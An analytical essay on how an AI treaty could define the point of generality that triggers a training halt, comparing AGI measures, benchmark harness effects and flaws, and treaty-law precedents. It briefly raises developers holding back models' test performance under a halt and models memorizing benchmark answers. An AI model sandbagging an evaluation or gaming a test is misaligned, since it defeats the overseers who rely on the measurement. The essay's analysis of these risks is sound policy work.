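# Fixed treaty wording or criteria revised by experts: defining when AI is general enough to trigger a halt

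## What a generality trigger is and who can change its meaning

A generality trigger is a condition in an international agreement on artificial intelligence. When an AI system meets the condition, member states must halt a stated activity, usually the training of still more capable systems. The condition is that the system is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds it. Neither term has an agreed exact definition, and even people who want a halt use "AGI" for several things. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of stopping short of AGI and superintelligence, distinguishes "weak" AGI, which works at about the average human level; "partial" AGI, which does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy; and "full" AGI, which can do roughly all intellectual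 work, unaided, at or beyond expert level. Negotiators who wrote only "AGI" into a treaty would leave open which of these they meant.

Such a halt has no fixed date, so its start depends on how the trigger is worded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, compare two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The survey dates from 2023 and forecasts have moved earlier since, so neither year is much use today, but the 69-year gap shows how much could depend on the choice between two phrases that negotiators might treat as interchangeable. Better wording would not end all disputes, because, as Sarma and colleagues also report, people with similar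 training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

### Three powers over one clause

A state becomes a party to a treaty by accepting it as binding, usually through ratification, the formal act that follows signature and often needs a parliament's consent. An amendment changes the treaty's text and normally binds only the parties that accept it. This is a serious defect for a halt, because one state could have to stop under the old test while a rival continues training under the new one. Negotiators often put technical matter in an annex instead, which is an attachment that the parties can usually change by a simpler procedure than the main text.

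Wherever the test is written, there are three different powers over it. Suppose a school must close in "extreme heat", which its rules put at 35 °C. Interpretation is deciding whether that means the temperature in the shade of the yard or at a desk under the roof. Application is reading the thermometer and declaring the school closed. Revision is replacing 35 with 38, if anyone is allowed to. A parent who wants the school open needs to persuade only one of the people who hold these powers.

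A treaty clause might say that training must stop once "a system performs as well as a skilled adult at most cognitive tasks". Interpreting this clause means deciding who counts as a skilled adult, and whether "system" covers only the model or also the software around it. Applying it means testing a particular model on those terms and issuing a certification, the official finding that the model does or does not meet the trigger. Revising it means changing its wording, for example from "most" to "nearly all". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly distinguishes between writing a criterion, certifying that a system meets it, and revising it.

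Interpreting a trigger can have much the same effect as revising it. If a rule applies above a set temperature, moving the thermometer from the roof to the shade may change the reading by more than three degrees, so a body that cannot change the threshold can still get the result it wants by choosing where to measure. A treaty that fixes the wording of its trigger but has no rules for interpreting it therefore settles less than its drafters may think.

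### Four ways to measure generality

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), defines five levels of AI performance by comparison with people. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The percentiles include only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who can write English. The paper separately classifies systems as narrow or general, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

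Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. In the January 2024 version of their table, no system had reached that level, and ChatGPT and its rivals of the time were rated "Emerging". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), read the scheme the same way for systems of about 2024. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also object that the scheme treats generality as either/or, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead. This matters for a treaty because a halt needs a yes or a no, so somebody must still choose which degree of breadth triggers it.

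Psychologists who test human minds offer a different starting point. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results, and adapt its test batteries to machines. AGI, for them, is AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten domains carry ten points each:

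- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A total of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give only two totals on their project page, 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the total is a plain sum, the pass mark determines how much a single gap matters. A system with perfect marks in nine domains and no long-term storage gets 90%, so it would fail a threshold of 95% but pass one of 90%. A negotiator might agree to lower the threshold by those five points, thinking the change was minor.

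François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of tests, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by the skills it already has. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In this version of the test, the test-taker faces a small grid game with no instructions or stated goal and has to work out the rules by acting. The score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people; reasoning that changes nothing in the game doesn't count as an action. A system succeeds if it matches human efficiency, on average, across private games it has never seen. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

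In its Charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". It provides no set of tests and doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours or the wages. Morris and colleagues like using economic value as a measure but point out that some intelligent activity has no market price, and that a capable system may stay out of use for legal or social reasons. The second problem is more serious in a halt clause. If the parties wait for evidence that AI has actually replaced workers, it will arrive only after companies have deployed the systems, and a company could keep measured replacement low by holding back its best model.

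OpenAI has not kept to one phrase either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) quotes a 2023 statement in which the company described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone without defining it, and promises openness about when and why the company's operating principles change. A company may do this with its own vocabulary, but under a treaty the same freedom would amount to holding all three powers at once.

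Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions of AGI on their own scale, and the results vary widely. They rate Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI as "Emerging", and OpenAI's labour standard three levels higher, as "Virtuoso".

### One model under four measures

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a good worked example because it comes close to passing one of the four measures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from two harnesses, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. The choice of harness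 affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still reached 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

An official certifying Astra on this measure would therefore have to decide first what counts as "the system". In July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for a harness that retains reasoning and compresses history. OpenAI was an interested party, but its interpretation may still be right, because a test that removes a memory aid customers will have could understate what the product can do. OpenAI was arguing for a higher score, though, and under a treaty that halted its training at a high score, it would have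 had strong reason to defend the Standard harness instead.

Astra has no published total score on the psychometric measure. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out language and outside knowledge, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of ability in reading, general knowledge or hearing. Memory is harder to judge. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, and the Provider Adapter supplies continuity from outside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues built their battery to discount compensatory strategies like this, so they might well refuse to credit it. If Astra has the same gap as GPT-5, it cannot score above 90% and does not meet their definition of AGI, however well it does on grid games.

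The DeepMind levels do not yet settle the question, since Morris and colleagues left the standard set of tasks for later work and a handful of benchmark scores cannot establish a percentile for "most tasks". The Charter's standard also remains open. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless suggested at the launch that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports both his remark and the view of ARC Prize's organisers that a near-perfect score on their own test is not proof of AGI, because closed and predictable puzzle worlds lack the open-endedness of the real world.

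So the same model passes or fails on learning efficiency depending on the harness, probably fails the psychometric profile, and has no verdict on the other two. More verdicts have been published on GPT-4, an older model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted it as AGI because of its breadth, while Hendrycks and colleagues scored it at 27%.

Further testing could supply Astra's missing results, but it could not settle which result the parties should act on, because the measures track different things. Aguilera Briones calls the performance, psychometric and skill-acquisition approaches three quantities rather than three estimates of one. Each measure also has preferences built into it. For example, equal weights count hearing as much as mathematics, and the hearing domain includes keeping a musical beat, so a system that could run a laboratory but not follow a rhythm would score below 100%. That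 weighting is defensible for describing a human-like mind but odd for preventing an accident.

The parties should choose a measure based on what they fear, and they may fear different things. At a Washington roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists convened in September 2025, one speaker described AGI as the labour of millions of programmers, another as "deception machines" that confuse governments, and a third as a system that speeds up AI research. The Charter's standard is closest to the first description, and none of the four measures directly tests for the second. Some tests are plainly worse than others at measuring what their designers intend, but the choice also depends partly on values, which measurement cannot settle.

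### Pushed outward or pulled inward

People can keep making a generality trigger harder to meet as systems approach it, so that the halt never starts. They can also make it so easy to meet that the halt starts for a system without the generality that the parties were worried about. Any of the three powers can be used for either purpose. An expert body could prevent a halt by revising "Competent" to "Virtuoso", by reading "system" as the bare model, or by never finishing the certification. It could start a halt too soon by accepting a single puzzle benchmark as proof of generality.

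Both errors can occur in good faith. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target" and releases new versions of its test as AI advances. This is sensible for a research programme, but if a treaty copied the practice without further rules, its test for generality would get harder indefinitely.

Aguilera Briones observes that the economic definition suits both firms that want to delay recognition of AGI, to limit their exposure to regulation, and firms that want to claim it has arrived, to raise capital, and that the same firm can take both positions with different audiences. A halt clause would make the second position riskier, since a boast like Brockman's could become evidence for stopping the company's training. A developer just below the threshold gains most from raising it, because it can then keep training and selling.

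Whether a trailing developer benefits from an early halt depends on what the halt forbids. If it caps capability at the threshold, an early halt holds the leader in place while others catch up, so the trailing developer should want a test that triggers sooner. If it bans all new training, an early halt preserves the leader's advantage, so the leader may want it instead.

States' interests are less certain because they have to be inferred from each state's position. A government whose companies lead shares those companies' reasons and has a military one as well. A state with no frontier developer gives up little by an early halt and avoids risks it had no say in. A state that could train in secret gains if the trigger is changed to apply earlier, because that stops its more visible rivals. The choice of measure also affects which countries bear the burden. Participants at the Washington roundtable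 contrasted American firms' emphasis on frontier breakthroughs with China's emphasis on spreading AI through existing industries. If that contrast holds, a test of peak ability would tend to affect American laboratories first, while a test of how much work AI has actually replaced could affect China sooner.

Any of these positions can change. Within weeks of Astra's release, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of one widely cited index. A company or government that wants the test moved inward when the treaty opens for signature may want it moved outward by the time the first certification is due.

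## Writing the test into the treaty text

Companies and governments can change sides on the test within months, so negotiators might fix it in the treaty text and give nobody a special power to revise it. A clause would name a measure and a threshold. Legislatures would approve both, and a party that later disliked the result would have to persuade the others to amend the treaty.

### From signature to amendment

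The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules that would govern such a clause over time. It has 119 parties, including China. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The rules are therefore a fair guide to how the two countries would argue over a halt.

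Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. A special meaning prevails if the parties intended it, so if a treaty defines AGI as a score of 90% on a named benchmark, that definition applies even if researchers use the term differently. The interpreter also takes into account later agreements between the parties about the meaning, and later practice that shows such agreement. Article 32 lets the interpreter consult the drafting records and the circumstances of the negotiation, either to confirm a reading or to choose one when Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

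Suppose the text requires a halt when "a system" scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the grid-game test. A competent lawyer could argue that "a system" means the model alone or the model together with its memory software. The treaty's purpose of preventing dangerous AI favours the second reading, because people would use the model with that software. The drafting record could favour the first. *ARC-AGI-3* announced in April 2026 that the official leaderboard would not use a harness (software built around the model), so delegates who had copied that method would have had the bare model in mind.

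None of these articles specifies who resolves disputes over a treaty's meaning. Unless the parties accept a court or arbitrators, each interprets the text for itself, and a majority cannot settle its meaning by resolution. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that whaling-commission resolutions Japan had not supported did not count as an agreement on what the whaling convention meant. Drafters can add a tribunal and their own rules of interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for AI agents that refuse to breach designated treaties, discusses this option.

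Amending the treaty is even harder. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires agreement between the parties. For treaties with more than two parties, Article 40 gives each the right to take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment binds only those that accept it. The old text still governs relations between a state that has accepted it and one that has not. A country cannot apply a training halt to some partners and not others, as it can with a tariff. If the United States and Britain adopt a corrected test that triggers sooner, and China keeps the old one, the United States must stop because of its obligation to Britain while China can keep training. Few governments would ratify such a correction before their rivals did.

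Article 41 lets some of the parties change the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it and the change neither harms the other parties' rights nor defeats the treaty's purpose. A group could probably adopt a stricter test this way. A looser test would expose the other parties to the systems the group kept training, so it should fail the conditions on both rights and purpose. The parties can replace the amendment rules in Articles 39 and 40 with an easier procedure, but only in the treaty itself.

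### The case for a test that is hard to change

The most familiar argument for fixed terms is predictability. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explains that a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, gets its content before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, gets much of its content afterwards from whoever judges the case. Rules are harder to write but easier to obey and apply, so drafting one is more likely to be worth the effort if many similar cases will arise.

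On that count alone, a generality trigger should be a standard, because only a handful of companies will ever come near it. But a single training run can be very expensive, and a government would like to know before it commits the money whether a rival could lawfully force it to stop. Kaplow was also writing about domestic law, where courts fill in the details a standard leaves open. Treaty parties that have no court, and don't trust each other to fill in those details, have more reason to settle them in advance with a rule.

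With a fixed test, each party also knows what it is giving up. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studied a random sample of 234 agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016), argues that states make their agreements flexible in ways that suit the uncertainty they face. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), her earlier paper, models states that do not know who will gain more from a deal. They can fix its terms for a limited period and renegotiate once they have learned more. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did roughly this. They agreed in 1968 to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

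An AI halt involves that kind of uncertainty, so her work is a better argument for a fixed test with an expiry date than for a permanent one. But expiry gives every party a veto over the next test. A government whose leading company was about to reach the threshold could wait for the old test to lapse.

Legislators who ratify a named test and a numerical threshold know what will start the halt, and voters can hold them to account for it. If they ratify "as determined by the expert body", they delegate that decision to people who have not yet been appointed. A fixed text also makes later pressure more visible, because a government that wants to exempt a domestic company's next model from the halt must openly ask the other parties for an amendment, withdraw, or claim that the text never meant what everyone thought. Two US-Soviet arms-control treaties show how much protection fixed wording gives.

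### A number that held

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. That limit has never changed. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, but both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime.

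They argued over the measurement instead. Each side estimated the other's yields from a distance, largely from the strength of seismic waves. The rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more seismic energy than the rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, so an analyst who applied a formula from Nevada would overestimate Soviet yields. The Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1984. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence consistent with Soviet compliance. That year, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's site, and in 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that allowed inspectors to measure large tests at the test site.

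The negotiators had also expected small errors. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the parties agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A generality trigger could include a similar allowance for noise in test scores, though it would be harder for a company to undo training that went slightly past the threshold than for a country to hold a smaller explosion next time.

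The cap survived the change of instruments because a kiloton is a unit of energy and meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. A benchmark score has no such unit, so it may not measure the same thing if the questions or the software change. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at that limit to become more capable, potentially much more, as algorithms and data improve. So although FLOP measure a definite quantity, a fixed limit would gradually become a worse guide to the danger, which did not happen with the 150-kiloton cap.

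### Words that acquired a new meaning

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article II defined the regulated system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a separate note, Agreed Statement D, the parties agreed to discuss limits on any future defences that used "other physical principles".

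In 1983, President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that considered weapons such as lasers in space. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television in October 1985 that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such devices. The legal argument came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, who read "currently consisting of" as limiting the Article V ban to the technology of 1972. On his reading, newer devices came only under Agreed Statement D, which restricted their deployment but not their testing. John Rhinelander, who had been legal adviser to the American negotiators, rejected this and said they had added "currently" to keep future technology inside the definition.

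Within days, after protests from Congress and allied governments, the administration promised to keep the programme within the older reading, while insisting that the new one was legally correct. In March 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, responded with a long review of what officials had told the Senate in 1972, how the two governments had behaved since, and the classified negotiating record. He concluded that the Senate had consented to the older reading and that no president could later replace it alone. Congress blocked money for tests that were allowed only under the new reading. The Senate also made its approval of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988 conditional on Nunn's principle. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading.

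This is good evidence that ratification can protect a text if officials explain it in detail and the legislature keeps the record, but much weaker evidence that a halt could rely on that protection. The reversal took almost eight years and depended on an opposition party with access to secret files. If one party to a halt claimed that "system" meant only the kind of model that existed at signature, it could do a great deal of training on other kinds in that time. Nunn's argument also came from the American constitution, so it would not restrain a government that its legislature cannot challenge.

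### Locking an AI benchmark

ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples. In May 2025, the best AI score was 3.0%. Negotiators might reasonably have written a fixed threshold of 85% on this test into a treaty, since the ARC Prize competition offered its grand prize at that level. By September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 95.0% for Astra and 89% or above for four other models. All five would have triggered the halt, although ARC Prize does not claim that even Astra is AGI.

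Part of that rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect this. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt had neither explained the code nor mentioned the benchmark. ARC Prize's researchers believe that developers' training data came to include many such puzzles, intentionally or not.

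SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, contained flawed tasks even though three experts had checked each one before OpenAI released the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that one of the company's older models could not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the set, so a system that could not guess such details would score no higher than about 84%, and might never reach a treaty threshold of 90% by ability alone. But a system could reach it by memorizing answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks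 that the company had considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By the lower of the audit's two counts, 200 tasks were broken. A model that solved all the other 531 would score 72.6%, so one that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Copying may also have helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' logs of past changes. A treaty that automatically replaced a faulty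 benchmark with its recommended successor would have adopted a second faulty one.

Expert vetting did not keep errors out of a mathematics benchmark either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had specialists write and check the problems in FrontierMath, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed a month later, together 42% of the original 350. When the answer key is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses marks. A treaty that locked in the first version would therefore have understated the ability of the best systems, possibly enough to delay a halt.

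Both Epoch AI and OpenAI used AI to find these faults, and OpenAI notes that reviewers can detect them more easily now than a short time ago. This is a problem for a permanent test, because the systems approaching the threshold are also the ones best able to find the test's flaws. Negotiators should expect to learn of serious errors after ratification, perhaps just as the first certification is due. Even METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has had to revise its measure.

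Most of this record comes from companies that wanted high scores. Under a halt, the same companies would have less reason to train on lookalike puzzles and more reason to hold back their models' performance during the test. OpenAI audited both programming benchmarks, and it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Its audits look careful to me, but if a treaty body relied on developers for such work, they would probably report leaked answers, which make scores too high, more often than wrong answer keys, which make them too low.

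### Specifying the testing setup

Even a benchmark with no faulty items needs a specified test procedure. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under one procedure and 99.9% under another, mostly because of differences in how much earlier work the model could access. In the official setup, as OpenAI described it in July, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters it discarded the oldest moves too. The model still had its brief notes but had to work out much of the game again on each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

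ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a threshold of 90%, Astra meets the trigger at every setting in the adapter and at none in the Standard harness. A threshold of 50% would not solve the problem, because Astra would then meet the trigger at three settings in the Standard harness and miss it at the other three.

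To prevent a dispute, the treaty would have to specify whether the model keeps its reasoning between moves, how much history it can hold, and what happens when that limit is reached. It would have to fix the effort level or count the best result at any level, as OpenAI does in its table. It would also have to set how many runs are enough, since ARC Prize uses one and does not average. A spending limit could also cause a dispute. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a maximum of $10,000 for a run, but the cheapest of the twelve Astra runs cost $17,332. If a treaty had copied that policy, a government that wanted to avoid a halt could have asked to annul all twelve.

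The text would also have to identify the games and the scoring formula. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set used for official scores. The formula is also easy to misread because it squares the ratio of human to AI moves. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for that level, and a score of 50% on a level means about 71% of human efficiency, not half.

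Such details go out of date quickly. Astra's launch announcement describes a new method for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in which the model keeps notes and searches its earlier work instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks. A treaty that specified the compression method used in the September test could have described an outdated product before anyone signed it.

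Drafters could avoid naming methods by counting the highest score under any harness. This would stop a developer from choosing a weak harness, but it could credit the model with work that people had done for it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. TNW reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% on the benchmark to clearing every level with Nvidia's harness.

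The natural fix is to exclude systems that someone has "specially prepared" for the test, the phrase ARC Prize's researchers use for their own leaderboard. But special preparation has no numerical definition. In Kaplow's terms, the rule now contains a standard, and somebody will have to interpret it when a developer claims that its harness is general and a rival government disagrees.

### Would a definition in words last longer?

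If benchmarks age badly, the drafters could leave them out and require a halt when a system "performs as well as a skilled adult at most cognitive tasks". This definition has no test answers that could leak and no maximum score that systems could reach. International law also allows the meaning of general words to change over time. In 2009, the International Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua that a right to navigate for "commerce", granted in an 1858 treaty, covered carrying tourists, because the parties had used a generic term and meant the treaty to last. "Cognitive tasks" could similarly come to include work that nobody does today.

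The reply is right that broad wording can age well. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and no benchmark result of the past year gives them reason to change that definition. But it lasts because it leaves almost everything to be decided later. Brockman and ARC Prize's organisers drew different conclusions about Astra, and a government could adopt either conclusion in good faith under the clause about skilled adults.

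That uncertainty can weaken a treaty between rivals. Suppose China considers Astra general and the United States does not. If the United States keeps training, China cannot tell whether this is an honest disagreement or a breach. Inspectors cannot settle the question, because the two governments may agree on every fact about the model. China then has a reason to resume training. With a benchmark, China could at least point to a score and a threshold, even if the score was a poor measure of generality.

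A benchmark gives limited certainty about when a halt will be triggered. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard setup was below 1% in March 2026, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September, so a company that planned a long training run around the March score would have badly misjudged when it would have to stop. But once the parties have agreed on the setup, a benchmark lets them agree on whether the threshold has been crossed.

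Scher and colleagues propose a halt to training runs above a FLOP limit and to research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt does not depend on the definition of superintelligence, and the parties can change the FLOP limit after the agreement takes effect.

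## A fixed purpose in the text and a revisable annex

Negotiators can write a broad prohibition into the treaty itself and put the numbers that inspectors use in an annex, which a smaller body can correct. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, has worked this way from the start. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for making technical details easier to change than the main text.

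### A ban wider than its list

Article II of the convention treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It does not list specific substances, so a chemist cannot escape the ban by inventing a new one.

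The names are in an annex, in three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 3 contains those that factories make in bulk, such as phosgene, and Schedule 2 falls in between. The schedules determine what states must declare and which plants inspectors visit routinely, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule because water companies and manufacturers use enormous amounts of it, but using it as a weapon is banned just as using sarin is. Investigators from the convention's own organisation found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

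A generality treaty on this model would forbid states from building a system that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, and would attach a test battery as an annex. A developer could still be in breach if its system scored below the threshold because of a faulty answer key. A treaty that used a fixed benchmark as the limit would not cover that case.

But the backstop would be weaker for AI than for chemicals. Laboratories can find an unlisted poison in victims' blood, and few people have an innocent reason to own a tonne of nerve agent. If the parties to an AI treaty set aside the test battery because it missed something, they would have no equally good test to use instead, and would be back to arguing about what "most cognitive tasks" means.

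### Adding the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out a short route for changing the annexes. Any party may propose a change. The Director-General, who heads the convention's staff, has 60 days to assess its consequences, and the Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it counts as approved and binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. If a party objects, the full conference of parties decides at its next session. The conference seeks consensus first and can then decide by a two-thirds majority, so a single objector can delay a change but cannot block it.

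The short route is for changes "of an administrative or technical nature", and states could dispute what counts as technical. The drafters settled much of this in advance by requiring the short route for every change to the chemical lists, however political, and ruling it out for the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand at short notice on another's territory. The drafters of a generality trigger would need to be equally explicit, because a psychologist might see a small cut in the pass mark as technical, while the company whose training it stopped would disagree.

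The parties first changed the schedules in 2019. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Article II already prohibited using Novichoks as weapons, but no schedule listed them, so the parties had no routine duty to declare them or open the relevant sites to inspectors.

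The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of the agents to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia later proposed its own list. The Council recommended the three-country proposal in January 2019. Russia objected within the 90 days, so the decision passed to the conference, and the two sides negotiated in the meantime. In November 2019 the conference adopted both the three-country proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus. The new entries took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

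So the procedure worked even though the state under suspicion objected, which is encouraging. But the parties could wait 20 months because the general ban covered Novichoks throughout. If a halt begins only when a system meets the test in the annex, no general ban applies while the parties revise that test. Even an unopposed change could take 360 days under Article XV if everyone used the full time allowed, about twice as long as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores took during 2026.

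Other arms-control negotiators have copied the division between text and annex. According to an analysis on the FAS website, the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has a formal amendment process for the whole treaty and a "simplified" one for minor technical changes to named parts of its protocol and annexes. The treaty has never entered into force, so these procedures can serve as a drafting model but have never been used.

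### Presuming an intention

Two drafts from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, apply this design to AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues is a later version with a different governing structure. Neither draft contains a generality trigger, because the halt would start soon after the agreement took effect, but both must define what would be halted.

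Article I in each draft prohibits the development of superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition in the paper's introduction instead requires superiority at all cognitive tasks. A system that excelled at virology but wrote poor poetry could meet the Article II definition and fail the one in the introduction. The Article II definition is closer to what the drafters fear, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it.

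The drafts avoid the need for such a test by requiring the parties to presume that a developer aims to create superintelligence if it exceeds the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation. The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, and a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Inspectors therefore have to establish only how much computation the developer used and whether it had permission. Neither draft lets the developer rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a large model could only forecast the weather. The developer would have to apply for an exemption beforehand.

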